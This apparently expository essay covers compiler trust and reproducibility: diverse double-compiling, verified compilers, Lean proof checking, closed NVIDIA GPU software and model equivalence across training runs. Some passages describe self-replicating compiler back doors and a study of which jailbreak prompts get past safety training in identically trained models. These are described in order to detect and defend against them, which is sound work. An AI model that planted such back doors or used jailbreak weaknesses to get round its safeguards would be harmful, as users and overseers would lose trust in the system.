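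If the assumptions in the middle column hold, Y does what S specifies whether or not it matches A, so people could just use Y. Wheeler compares them anyway because if everyone built each new release with T, an attacker would only have to compromise T. With the comparison, the attacker has to compromise both compilers in the same way to avoid detection.

### Three demonstrations

Wheeler first tested TinyCC, using GCC as the second compiler, T. The comparison failed at first, and he traced the failure to two ordinary faults in TinyCC. TinyCC mistranslated a line in its own source that checks whether a number is small enough for a short instruction. As a result, a copy of TinyCC compiled by GCC generated three-byte instructions where a copy compiled by TinyCC generated six-byte ones for the same operation. TinyCC also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two,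 so those two bytes contained whatever was already in memory. After Wheeler worked around both faults, the files matched.

He then tested a pair of small Lisp compilers by the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk, who had deliberately corrupted one of them. Both compilers could reproduce themselves from the clean source and produced the same code for a program that calculates factorials. Their output differed for a program called `login`, which the corrupted compiler replaced with another version. When he used an ordinary Lisp system as T, Y matched the uncorrupted compiler but not the corrupted one. The differences included code that looked for `login`, which no compiler has a good reason to contain.

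The largest test was of GCC. Wheeler's colleague Aaron Hatcher had tried to check the copies that came with Fedora Linux, but Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how it built them, and even a developer at its sponsor Red Hat couldn't supply the missing details. So Wheeler built his own copy of GCC 3.0.4 and used Intel's C compiler as T. He chose such an old version partly because Intel's compiler rejected several newer ones.

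This comparison also failed at first. GCC's binary included the name of the directory where Wheeler built it, so he had to use the same directory name for both builds. A more serious problem took him much longer to find. According to GCC's manual, the build recompiled everything, but it copied one library from an earlier stage, so the finished binary mixed the output of two compilers. After he corrected the build, all seven files matched, including the main compiler, which was about 6.2 million bytes.

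The GCC test shows that the technique works on a large, widely used compiler. Wheeler had built A himself, so the test is not evidence about the GCC binaries other people were running. The test also took far more work than one would expect from four steps, mostly to make the build reproducible.

### How independent the second compiler has to be

When Wheeler calls T "trusted", he means only that it translates S correctly. T can be slow and full of bugs, and it can even contain back doors aimed at other programs. To escape detection, an attacker would have to put the same compromise into both compilers, with exactly the same effect on the output. The attacker would also have to guess which compiler a defender will choose, and the defender can use several in turn, or write one and keep it secret.

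In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different programmers write the same program, and found that if one version failed on some input, another was more likely than chance to fail on it too. This seems to count against relying on separately written programs. Wheeler replies that such failures are honest mistakes, whereas a back door that copies itself takes deliberate and clever programming, so two teams won't write the same one by accident. His reply is convincing for back doors but not for bugs. If T and A mistranslate S in the same way, Y will match A and both will be wrong. Two compilers written by the same AI model might also share mistakes.

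Two compilers can also contain the same back door if one helped to build the other. Wheeler recommends a T that shares no code with A and that no version of A has ever compiled. It can also be a problem if T helped to build A. In Wheeler's TinyCC test, GCC had built the first TinyCC in the chain and then served as T, so a back door in GCC could have affected both compilers. That was fine for a demonstration, but a real check would need a better T. A C compiler that people have built up from hex0 is a good candidate, because they used no downloaded compiler to make it. Wheeler also suggests using an old compiler from its original disks, because whoever made it could hardly have planned an attack on a program that didn't exist yet.

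The comparison does not test tools that both sides use. In the GCC test, both sides used the same assembler, linker, C library and operating system. If the assembler had added a back door to every program, A and Y would both have contained it and still matched. Malka and colleagues point out that the tampered `strip` would go unnoticed for the same reason.

This doesn't refute Wheeler's theorem, because such a tool would break the assumption that T's translation is correct. His remedy is to count the other tools as part of A and run the check on a different system. In principle, A could include everything that runs on a computer. People would then need the source of all of it, and a substitute for each tool on T's side.

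A check also covers only the release tested. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which someone adds a self-copying back door to the source of one version and removes it from the next. Anyone who compares only the source from before and after that version will see nothing wrong, but the later binary still contains the back door. So he recommends repeating the check for every release, or at least at unpredictable times.

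### Verified compilers

Diverse double-compiling can show that a compiler's binary matches its source, but errors in the source may still make the compiler translate programs wrongly. A verified compiler comes with a mathematical proof that its output behaves as the source program specifies. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed at the French research institute Inria. They wrote most of it in Coq, a proof assistant (a program for writing proofs that a computer can check). CompCert translates a program in a series of small steps. The developers proved that each step preserves the program's behaviour, so the whole series does too.

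CompCert's proof seems to make a practical difference. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. Every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point, but CompCert's wrong code came from parts that the proof didn't cover at the time.

CompCert's proof applies to its source code, however. To get a binary, the developers convert that source into OCaml and compile it with an ordinary OCaml compiler. A compromised OCaml compiler could add a back door to that binary without affecting the proof.

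CakeML, a language related to OCaml, avoids this problem. Its compiler is written in CakeML itself. The developers ran the compiler on its own source inside another proof assistant, HOL4, where each step was a logical deduction. This produced a theorem that a particular sequence of machine-code bytes is a correct CakeML compiler. No ordinary compiler had produced those bytes, so they could not have inherited a back door from an earlier CakeML binary.

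Each method leaves something for people to trust:

| Method | What it establishes | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse double-compiling | The compiler's binary matches its source | The source, T, and every tool that both sides use |
| CompCert | The compiler's source translates C correctly | The formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, Coq's proof checker, the conversion to OCaml, the OCaml compiler, the assembler and the linker |
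| CakeML | The compiler's machine code translates CakeML correctly | The formal definitions of CakeML and of the processor's instructions, HOL4's proof checker, and the software that loads the compiler |

All of them also depend on the hardware. Wheeler thinks diverse double-compiling could in principle extend to chips, but people would need a reliable way to tell whether two chips are the same, and manufacturers often keep the final layout secret, even from a chip's designers.

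### Small checkers and very large proofs

The table includes proof checkers, but these can be much simpler than compilers. Finding a proof may take a long search, whereas checking one only means confirming that each line follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. Wheeler used a program called Prover9 to find proofs of his theorems and a simple separate program, ivy, to check every step, so a mistake in Prover9 couldn't have made a bad proof look valid.

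The same reasoning applies if an AI system writes the proof. Anthropic reported that dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* if *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995 in a 129-page paper that took other mathematicians months to verify. The agents rewrote a simplified version of his argument in the language of the Lean proof assistant. They wrote 13 million lines in 11 days.

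According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean code except the one-line statement of the theorem. Reading the proof at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 15 months, so it is very unlikely that anyone has read it all. The proof uses 29,511 intermediate theorems, but nobody has to check whether each one means what the AI agents intended. The agents proposed several false statements, which other agents caught early. This saved effort, but correctness didn't depend on it, since Lean wouldn't have accepted a proof of a false statement.

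Two independent checkers, comparator and nanoda, also accepted the proof. An extra checker serves much the same purpose as T in diverse double-compiling. Checkers are compiled programs too, and a fault or back door in one is less likely to affect another with a different origin.

Mathematicians already accepted Fermat's Last Theorem, so the Lean check mattered more for OpenAI's September 2026 result that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. AI agents had found that proof themselves, and Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in it.

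People can audit the checkers and the statements, even though they can't audit these proofs. If AI agents wrote a compiler together with a proof of its correctness, people could in principle rely on the compiler in the same way without reading either, though they wouldn't necessarily understand it. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, has praised Claude's version. But according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks people learn nothing about mathematics from it.

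People can also lose the benefit of a small checker by trusting more than they realise. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines that Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem. The lines exploit a function that extracts part of a text. When asked for one byte at an enormously high position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Lean has an option to accept the results of compiled code as facts, which let Trail of Bits prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement, including the theorem, follows from that contradiction.

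The compiled code was wrong, but the checker had no fault. The option had added Lean's compiler to the software people had to trust. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days. Listing the false proof's axioms in Lean would have shown an extra one for the compiled code, whereas Claude's proof uses only the three standard axioms.

### Proving the right thing

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the one they wanted. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement is one line about whole numbers. Anthropic also used a computer to confirm that this line matched the version already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

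The classification of finite simple groups has a much longer specification. This theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Scientific American put the human proof at some 15,000 pages. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) first had to deal with 26 exceptional groups that fit no general pattern before he could state the theorem in Lean. He defined most of them by listing equations that their elements satisfy. One wrong symbol in these equations could describe a different group, and the formal statement would no longer match the theorem that mathematicians know. Getting the definitions right still takes human attention. In a discussion in the Lean community (2025) chat archive, someone asked how a team that had used AI to formalise a proof knew that its definitions and statements were right. Auguste Poiroux, a member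 of the team, replied that they had checked the critical ones by hand.

Specifications for software are harder to get right, because they have to describe real languages and machines. Yang and colleagues found that CompCert's formal description of PowerPC processors left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that doesn't exist on real PowerPC processors, even though its proof was valid for the processor in the description.

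An accurate specification can also leave out something people care about. CompCert's theorem gives no guarantee for a C program that reads past the end of an array, because the C standard doesn't define what should happen then. The theorem also doesn't cover how long a program takes to run, though attackers can sometimes work out a secret key from small differences in timing. And if the source of `login` accepts a secret password, a verified compiler will preserve that behaviour.

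Some layers of a machine learning toolchain are much easier to specify than others. A GPU kernel that multiplies matrices has a short mathematical definition, plus rules for rounding. Training code is harder to specify because people judge it mainly by the model it produces, and nobody has a formal definition of a good model. A proof could show that the code carries out a stated training algorithm, but people would still have to test whether that algorithm produces the model they want.

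## Closed drivers, firmware and libraries under machine learning

Bootstrapping, diverse double-compiling and compiler proofs all start from source code. Anyone who trains a model with PyTorch on an NVIDIA GPU relies on several programs that outsiders can copy but can't rebuild, because NVIDIA doesn't publish their source.

### From PyTorch to the chip

Most of the arithmetic in a PyTorch training step is matrix multiplication. In late 2026 the work passes through these layers:

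| Layer | Status | Licence, dates and size |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Open source | BSD-style licence |
| Triton and LLVM, which compile GPU kernels | Open source | MIT for Triton, Apache 2.0 with exceptions for LLVM |
| `ptxas`, which produces the GPU's machine code | Closed binary | Part of NVIDIA's CUDA Toolkit. Version 13.4 came out in September 2026 |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN, the numerical libraries | Closed binaries | NVIDIA's own licences |
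| NCCL, which moves numbers between GPUs | Open source | Apache 2.0 since version 2.29.7 |
| User-mode driver, which takes requests from programs | Closed binary | NVIDIA's own licence |
| Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver inside the operating system's kernel | Open source | MIT and GPLv2, first published in May 2022 |
| Firmware for the GPU System Processor | Closed, signed binary | 39 MB in a 2022 driver |
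| The chip | Unpublished design | |

For common operations, PyTorch usually calls cuBLAS or cuDNN. Researchers can also write their own GPU kernels in Triton, a Python-based language. Triton's compiler uses LLVM, an open compiler framework, to produce PTX, a human-readable assembly language. `ptxas` then turns the PTX into machine code in a format that NVIDIA doesn't document.

That last step can affect the results. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, point out that a chip maker's assembler may reorder a sum, which can change how the total is rounded. If a program comes without machine code, the driver translates the PTX when the program starts. A driver update can then change the bits of the result even if the program hasn't changed.

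The open layers depend on `ptxas` too. Anyone can read the source of NCCL, which has had an Apache licence since NVIDIA's *NCCL v2.29.7 Release*, but building it requires NVIDIA's compiler. Building PyTorch's GPU kernels requires it as well.

In December 2025 NVIDIA introduced CUDA Tile, a newer way to write GPU kernels. It published the source of *CUDA Tile IR*, the format for such programs, but only the driver or a closed compiler called `tileiras` can turn that format into machine code. NVIDIA's *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton* describes ongoing work to connect Triton to this format. On that route, the closed compiler would handle steps that open-source Triton and LLVM code handles now, such as dividing a calculation among the GPU's threads. The closed share of the work could therefore grow even as NVIDIA publishes more source.

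### An open driver with closed firmware

NVIDIA released the first open version of its Linux kernel modules in 2022. The installer for driver 595.84 defaults to the open version, and GPUs from the Blackwell generation onwards require it, according to NVIDIA's instructions. The installer includes precompiled copies, but people can build the open modules from source instead, so a rebuild test is possible for this layer. The user-mode driver is the same closed binary either way.

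The open modules also need the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on the GPU that starts and manages the chip. It runs closed firmware. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's moved most of the code to firmware* reported that when NVIDIA published the modules, Linux developer Hector Martin objected that the company had first moved most of the driver's code into that firmware. The website threedots.ovh examined the firmware in a 2022 driver and found a single 39 MB program without the internal names that would help someone read it. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* later reported a total of 62 MB of firmware for three GPU generations.

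The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature before it runs the firmware. Developers of Nova, a newer open driver, have therefore had to write code that extracts the signature and takes the chip through the checks, as the Linux kernel mailing list's *[PATCH 00/31] gpu* shows. If NVIDIA published the firmware's source, people could rebuild the same bytes and reuse the existing signature. But they couldn't run a repaired version, because its bytes would no longer match the signature.

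### Why copying isn't enough

If two teams build PyTorch from source and both download cuBLAS, their copies of cuBLAS will match, but this shows only that NVIDIA sent both teams the same file. In bootstrapping terms, each closed part is a seed. Nobody outside NVIDIA can regenerate the 2022 GSP firmware, which alone is about 200,000 times as large as the smallest hex0.

People who want to keep a toolchain alive could archive the closed files, but they would depend on NVIDIA's permission. The January 2025 version of NVIDIA's *End User License Agreement* for CUDA lets Linux users copy and pass on the files unmodified, but forbids them to decompile or disassemble them. NVIDIA can also end the licence if it stops offering the software in a country or decides that offering it no longer makes commercial sense, and users must then destroy their copies. Even a lawful archive would have limited use,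 since nobody could adapt the old files to a new chip.

These parts also affect nearly every number in a model. cuBLAS does many of the multiplications, and `ptxas` compiles the code for most of the others. Each training step builds on the weights from the previous one, so a fault in cuBLAS or `ptxas` could spread through the whole model.

Yang and colleagues found a fault of this kind in cuBLAS. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of products, so if both matrices contain only ones, each entry should equal the number of terms in its sum. For one sum of 8,648 terms, cuBLAS returned 8,640. It had divided the sum among nine groups of threads, each of which took 15 steps of 64 terms. Together they added 8,640 terms and left out the last eight.

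The fault affected only 60 of 110,813 randomly chosen matrix sizes on one type of GPU, and PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication never uses the faulty algorithm. Yang and colleagues tested cuBLAS from outside and worked out a rule that predicted every failure, with no false alarms, in about 1.5 million multiplications per library version on another GPU. But they couldn't correct cuBLAS itself without its source code. A rebuild of PyTorch would have included the same fault and still passed a reproducibility check.

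### AMD's ROCm

ROCm, AMD's equivalent of CUDA, is much more open. AMD publishes the source of the Linux driver, the compiler and the main numerical libraries. One of these libraries, rocBLAS, has public source, although Yang and colleagues describe it as closed. The LLVM-based compiler generates the GPU's machine code itself, and AMD documents that machine code, so ROCm has no equivalent of `ptxas`.

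The firmware and the chip remain closed. The AMD firmware in Linux's shared collection takes up 80 MB, according to Phoronix, and covers many more types of GPU than NVIDIA's 62 MB.

Open-source code makes it easier to find out why a GPU's results vary between runs, though it doesn't make them repeatable. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* reports that, in a test, training the DeepSeek-V4 model gave different bits from run to run, even with the usual settings for repeatable results. AMD traced the differences to two groups of GPU kernels. Anyone with the source can check that explanation, whereas a user who saw the same behaviour in the closed-source cuBLAS library would have to infer the cause without seeing the code.

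### Other drivers for NVIDIA GPUs

Independent programmers have also written open drivers for NVIDIA's chips. The newest, nvdriver, replaces NVIDIA's core Linux kernel module, and CUDA and PyTorch run on it unchanged. The driver's developer used Anthropic's Claude to work out how NVIDIA's driver communicates with other software, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Nvdriver* (2026). Version 0.1 appeared on 29 November 2026 and version 0.2 less than three days later.

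Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) lists nine generations of GPU that nvdriver is meant to support. The developers have tested it most on the Tesla V100, a 2017 server card too old for NVIDIA's own open modules. Langner (2026), in *nvdriver*, notes that the firmware and the CUDA libraries still come from NVIDIA. He also mentions a user whose card crashed and gave unusable results at the higher memory speed nvdriver can set, but ran stably at the normal speed.

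For machine learning, nvdriver mainly gives owners of older cards an open version of a layer that NVIDIA has already opened on newer ones. It also suggests that AI tools can make reverse engineering much less work, which could help people replace other closed parts.

Nova, the driver whose developers had to handle the firmware signatures, is intended for the standard Linux kernel. Hubbard (2026), in *[PATCH v3 00/30] gpu*, reported in February that Nova ran on two consumer GPUs, but that work on data-centre GPUs, which companies use to train large models, was still to come. Hubbard's June version of the patches still relied on a specific release of NVIDIA's GSP firmware.

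NVK provides an open-source version of a different layer, the user-mode driver, but for graphics rather than CUDA. In June 2026 it gained experimental support for DLSS, NVIDIA's technology for sharpening images in games. James (2026), in *Open-source Vulkan driver NVK gains experimental DLSS support*, explains that NVK does this by loading CUDA programs that NVIDIA has already compiled. The GPU kernels in those programs therefore remain closed, even though the driver that runs them is open.

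### PyTorch without a GPU

People can avoid the closed GPU software by running PyTorch on a CPU. GCC can compile its C++ code, so a chain that starts from hex0 could in principle reach PyTorch. The CPU and the computer's firmware remain closed.

Guix's main package collection accepts only free software, so it builds PyTorch from source, without CUDA. AMD has contributed ROCm packages to a related Guix collection, which gives users a GPU option with far fewer closed parts. NixOS, by contrast, lets users install closed software. Its package collection, Nixpkgs, marks the prebuilt version of Triton as non-free because it contains `ptxas`, although Triton's own licence is free.

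Debian's developers have found Triton hard to build under their rules. In a mailing list message, a packager described having to patch it because the build would "happily download dependencies unconditionally" (Debian, 2024). According to Debian's package tracker, the Debian package was still at version 2.0.0 in May 2025, when the current version was 3.3.1. A distribution that requires everything to be built from source can easily fall behind software that changes this fast.

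The main drawback of avoiding GPUs is slower computation. A CPU can run small models, train very small ones and check individual calculations, but nobody could train a leading model on CPUs in a reasonable time.

### How Hawkeye recovered a chip's arithmetic

A GPU's calculation is hard to check on another kind of processor because the results often differ even when nobody has tampered with either processor. Computers store most fractional numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. In FP16, a common 16-bit format, 65,504 − 65,504 + 1 gives 1 if the computer works from left to right. If it first adds −65,504 and 1, the result rounds back to −65,504, because FP16 cannot store −65,503, and the total is 0.

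NVIDIA's GPUs do most matrix multiplication in circuits called Tensor Cores, and NVIDIA doesn't fully document how these add and round. In March 2026, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, worked this out by giving the circuits carefully chosen numbers. A Tensor Core instruction adds 16 products to a running total for each number in its output. They tested three main properties:

- **Order.** They set some products to very large values that cancel out and the rest to tiny values. If the circuit adds the large values together in one step, they cancel and the tiny values survive. Otherwise a large value swallows some of the tiny ones. Trying every possible group of products showed that chips of the Ampere generation add the running total and the first eight products, then add the other eight. The later Hopper generation adds everything in one step.
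- **Precision.** They added 1, −1 and a small number, and kept reducing the small number until it vanished from the result. Ampere chips keep 24 binary digits while adding, and Hopper chips keep 25.
- **Rounding.** Numbers just too long to fit showed that the circuits cut off the extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

Badash and colleagues then wrote a program that follows the same steps on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the GPUs' bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices, and on much larger matrices. The tests covered three generations of GPU and three number formats.

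Badash and colleagues found that the Ampere and Lovelace generations add in the same way, but one example in the paper shows a short sum that comes out differently on a chip from each. They don't explain the difference, but the random tests are stronger evidence than a single example.

The program took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on a laptop processor. An Ampere A100 running at its rated speed needs about half a millisecond for the FP16 version, so the replay is roughly 100,000 times slower. It is fast enough to check a few multiplications but too slow to repeat a large training run.

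Hawkeye also covers only the Tensor Core instruction, which Badash and colleagues called from their own GPU kernels. They left attention (the operation that lets a language model relate words), convolutions and complete models for later work. To replay a multiplication that cuBLAS performed, an auditor also has to know how cuBLAS arranges thousands of these instructions.

### Reconstructing cuBLAS from outside

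Yang and colleagues supplied much of that missing information in September 2026. They used a similar trick with a large value, its negative and a tiny value. In one test, cuBLAS added 576 products. The tiny value came first, and all the others were zero except for the large pair, which they moved along the sequence one place at a time. The result was zero until the pair reached position 192, and then it was the tiny value. cuBLAS had evidently started a new subtotal there, so the large values cancelled out without erasing the tiny one. By moving the pair further, they found that cuBLAS splits this sum into three parts of 192 products.

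cuBLAS has a function that names the algorithm it would use for matrices of a given size, though it leaves out details that fix the bits. Yang and colleagues worked out those details for each possible answer, and then wrote matching GPU kernels in Triton. Their version gave the same bits as cuBLAS for 110,753 of the 110,813 random matrix sizes, with ten sets of inputs for each. The other 60 were the ones on which cuBLAS drops terms.

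cuBLAS is closed, but people now have readable source that gives the same results for a large part of what it does, so they could keep that part working, correct it or adapt it. The replacement runs at 56 to 93% of cuBLAS's speed on large multiplications, but it can be faster when the same GPU kernel also does the model's next operation.

Somebody has to repeat the analysis for each new generation of cuBLAS and each new chip. The replacement also runs on the same Tensor Cores and goes through `ptxas`, so people still have to trust both.

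### Testing outputs and auditing the mechanism

More than a million matching results are good evidence that cuBLAS has few ordinary bugs, but much weaker evidence that nobody has deliberately tampered with it. Suppose somebody changed cuBLAS to give a wrong answer only when four particular 16-bit values appeared in a particular place. The four values total 64 bits, so if every combination is equally likely, a random test has one chance in 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion, of finding the change.

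An auditor can do better by replaying multiplications from the actual training run, since any that triggered the change would give a different result. But replaying is so slow that the auditor could check only a sample. Checking a random 1% of the multiplications gives a 1% chance of catching a single altered one, or about a 95% chance of catching at least one if the attacker altered 300. Replaying also requires somebody to have saved the inputs and outputs.

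Auditing the mechanism means examining the instructions, which can reveal a trigger that never fires in a test. Yang and colleagues automated part of this with a program that reads two compiled GPU kernels, works out the order in which each adds its numbers, and determines whether their outputs will always be identical bit for bit. It doesn't run the kernels, so its answer doesn't depend on which inputs are chosen. Across 51,152 variants of GPU kernels, it never reported two as equivalent when their outputs differed. However, it reads PTX rather than the machine code that `ptxas` produces, so it would miss a change that `ptxas` made.

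Comparing outputs also can't detect tampering that doesn't change them. For instance, a driver or firmware program that sent a copy of a company's weights to someone else would pass every arithmetic test.

### Closed processors under hex0

The chain from hex0 to GCC runs on closed hardware too. Intel and AMD processors contain microcode, low-level instructions that the makers can update, and motherboards have their own firmware. Outsiders can't inspect most of this. A compromised processor could alter a compiler during the build, just as a compromised GPU could alter weights during training, so trusting a bootstrapped GCC also requires trusting the machine that built it.

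But the GPU stack requires more trust than the hex0 chain, whose closed parts are all below the software. On an NVIDIA GPU, the closed parts also include a compiler and large libraries, the kind of binaries that people avoid by building from hex0.

People can also check a CPU's work more easily than a GPU's. A reproducible build of GCC should give the same bits on an Intel processor, on an AMD one and in an emulator. Faase could write an emulator for the early stages because Intel documents its instructions. Different generations of GPU from the same maker often give different results even when nothing is wrong, so a mismatch proves little unless someone has worked out how the GPUs do their arithmetic. Hawkeye now allows this kind of comparison for one operation.

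An attack through the processor would also be harder to target than one through cuBLAS. The processor runs every kind of program, so its maker would have to build in a way to identify a compiler by its instructions, perhaps a compiler that nobody had written when the chip was designed. Someone tampering with cuBLAS would already know that its users are multiplying matrices. The attacker could also adjust the attack regularly, since NVIDIA released new versions of CUDA in both May and September 2026.

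NVIDIA could remove much of this difference by publishing the source of `ptxas` and its numerical libraries and documenting its machine code, as AMD already does for its own GPUs. It would not have to reveal how its chips work.

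## What counts as the same model

Yang and colleagues' replacement for part of cuBLAS is a different program from NVIDIA's, but its output was bit-for-bit identical for nearly every matrix size they tried. Whether they regenerated that part of cuBLAS depends on what counts as the same. The question is harder for a trained model, because two honest training runs rarely end with the same weights.

### Three standards

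People can compare an original with a rebuild in three ways:

| Standard | Two programs meet it if | Two models meet it if |
|---|---|---|
| Bitwise equivalence | Their files contain identical bits | Their weights contain identical bits |
| Functional equivalence | They do the same thing for every possible input | Their outputs are identical, or within a stated tolerance, for every possible input |
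| Behavioural equivalence | They give matching results on a stated set of tests | They get matching results on a stated set of tests, such as average scores within a stated margin |

Two programs with identical bits do the same thing for every input if they run on the same machine under the same conditions, so they also get the same test results. But two binaries can do the same thing with different bits, as with Wheeler's 2 + 2 program, and two programs can pass the same tests and still do different things. For example, a program that correctly identifies leap years and one that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 agree on every year from 1901 to 2099. Testing them on all 199 of those years would show no difference, but they disagree about 2100, which isn't a leap year.

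Different model files can represent the same function. A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. If somebody swaps two units in a layer, along with their weights, the file changes but the network still calculates the same function, apart from possible rounding differences. Matching test scores are weaker evidence that two models are the same. If one model gets the first six of ten questions right and another gets the last six right, both score 60%, but they have only two correct answers in common.

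Identical weights can give different outputs when run on different hardware or software. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split one model across four GPUs instead of two, which changed the order of some additions and, as a result, some of the model's predicted words. With a 4-bit number format, 18 times as many words changed as with a common 16-bit one. A test of functional equivalence between models therefore usually needs a tolerance, such as a maximum difference of one percentage point in any next-word probability.

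The tolerance has to be tight, since Rhyner and colleagues warn that the tolerances used to test GPU kernels could let many incorrect kernels through. Small differences can also add up. If ten successive rebuilds each stay within one percentage point of the one before, the last could be ten points away from the original, so rebuilders should compare each one with the original.

### Comparing packages after normalisation

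Bitwise comparison rejects many harmless rebuilds of ordinary software. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) collected 12,180 popular releases from the Python Package Index (PyPI) and used two automatic tools, macaron and oss-rebuild, to try to rebuild the 10,449 that contained only Python code. They compared the results with the published packages byte for byte, then again after normalisation, which converts both packages to a standard form to remove harmless differences.

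| | macaron | oss-rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases rebuilt | 7,106 | 5,908 |
| Identical byte for byte | 1,092 (15.4% of rebuilds) | 1,131 (19.1% of rebuilds) |
| Rebuilds confirmed to use equivalent source | 5,960 | 5,541 |
| Equivalent after normalisation | 3,588 (60.2% of those with equivalent source) | 4,374 (78.9% of those with equivalent source) |

The percentages have different denominators. Normalisation accepted about 50% of all macaron rebuilds and 74% of all oss-rebuild rebuilds. Checking the source first is important because the tools sometimes chose the wrong version. For example, when macaron tried to rebuild version 1.5.2 of the freezegun package, it built version 1.5.1.

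Most of the differences were in the packages' metadata, which includes the name of the tool that packed each package and a hash for every file. A harmless change to a file therefore also changes its hash in the metadata. Dietrich and White wrote a program, daleq4py, that ignores the packing tool's name if the tool is on a trusted list. It also removes comments and formatting from Python files before comparing them.

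A normalisation rule is safe only if it never gives the same standard form to two packages that behave differently, though it may fail to recognise some that behave alike. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so a safe tool has to leave some harmless differences for people to check. Even the rule about comments assumes that a program won't read its own source file. Python ignores comments, but a program can open that file and read them, so an attacker could in principle hide data there. Dietrich and White had people review the rules carefully, but there is no machine-checked proof that the rules are safe.

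Normalisation is also useful when the second builder chooses different tools, for instance to expose a compromised compiler. Dietrich, White and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds*, compared 14,156 pairs of Java packages that different organisations had built from equivalent source. In 26.5% of the pairs, at least one compiled file differed. Looser standards of equivalence reduced the share to as little as 13.7%.

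The PyPI results leave out packages with compiled parts, which neither tool can rebuild. Many machine learning libraries, including PyTorch, have compiled parts. For weights, a normalisation rule could sort the units in each layer into a standard order, which would undo any swap of units. The rule wouldn't make two separate training runs match, because they usually produce models that give different answers.

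### How much a random seed changes

Training normally starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order. Both depend on the random seed, a number that starts the random number generator. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that have similar average scores but give different answers to individual questions.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measured how random seeds affect RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model. They trained it further on each of 13 tasks, using five seeds per task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85% and typically varied by less than half a percentage point, yet two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy averaged 68% and two runs disagreed on 21% of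 the questions.

Average scores can also vary considerably. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that scores on a 1,000-question test varied between training runs by about twice the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of questions. A rebuilt model could therefore score several points below the original even if nobody made a mistake. Some traits are less stable than others. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), certain measures of cognitive bias were near zero with some seeds and much higher with others.

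In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared which harmful requests 150 models refused. The models had a billion weights each and the same safety training, and the researchers tested them on 3,212 prompts designed to get around that training. For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between the two models' refusal rates on individual prompts, with 1 meaning a perfect correspondence.

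| What the two models have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same main training run, followed by safety training in a different order | 0.984 |
| The same data and seed, but separate main training runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, but different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the seed | 0.779 |

Chang and colleagues found that repeating a run with its original seed helped only slightly, though they tested this on just one of their 25 datasets. Tiny rounding differences between the runs grow as training continues. An inexact rerun is therefore almost a new model when it comes to refusals. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) showed in *Open-1B* that exact reruns are possible, but making runs exactly repeatable slows training.

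The data influenced how often a model refused more than it influenced which prompts the model refused. It explained about half of the variation in the overall refusal rate, while the training run explained about a third. A rebuilt model could therefore match the original's refusal rate and still comply with requests that the original refused. Chang and colleagues suggest that each new run may need its own adversarial testing.

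Larger models may vary less across random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models' next-word predictions became more alike again late in training, while smaller models' never did. Agreement was weakest on rare words, which a random sample of tests is also least likely to include.

### What clean tests can show

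Suppose a rebuilt model deviates from the original in a share *p* of uses. The chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, testers set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean tests, people can be 95% confident that the deviation rate is below 0.03%. This still allows up to 300,000 deviations in a billion uses. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would take about three billion clean tests.

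Separately trained models disagree so often that testers who compared every answer would find a difference almost at once. Testers therefore have to count only serious differences, such as dangerous advice that the original model wouldn't have given, and somebody has to judge which differences are serious.

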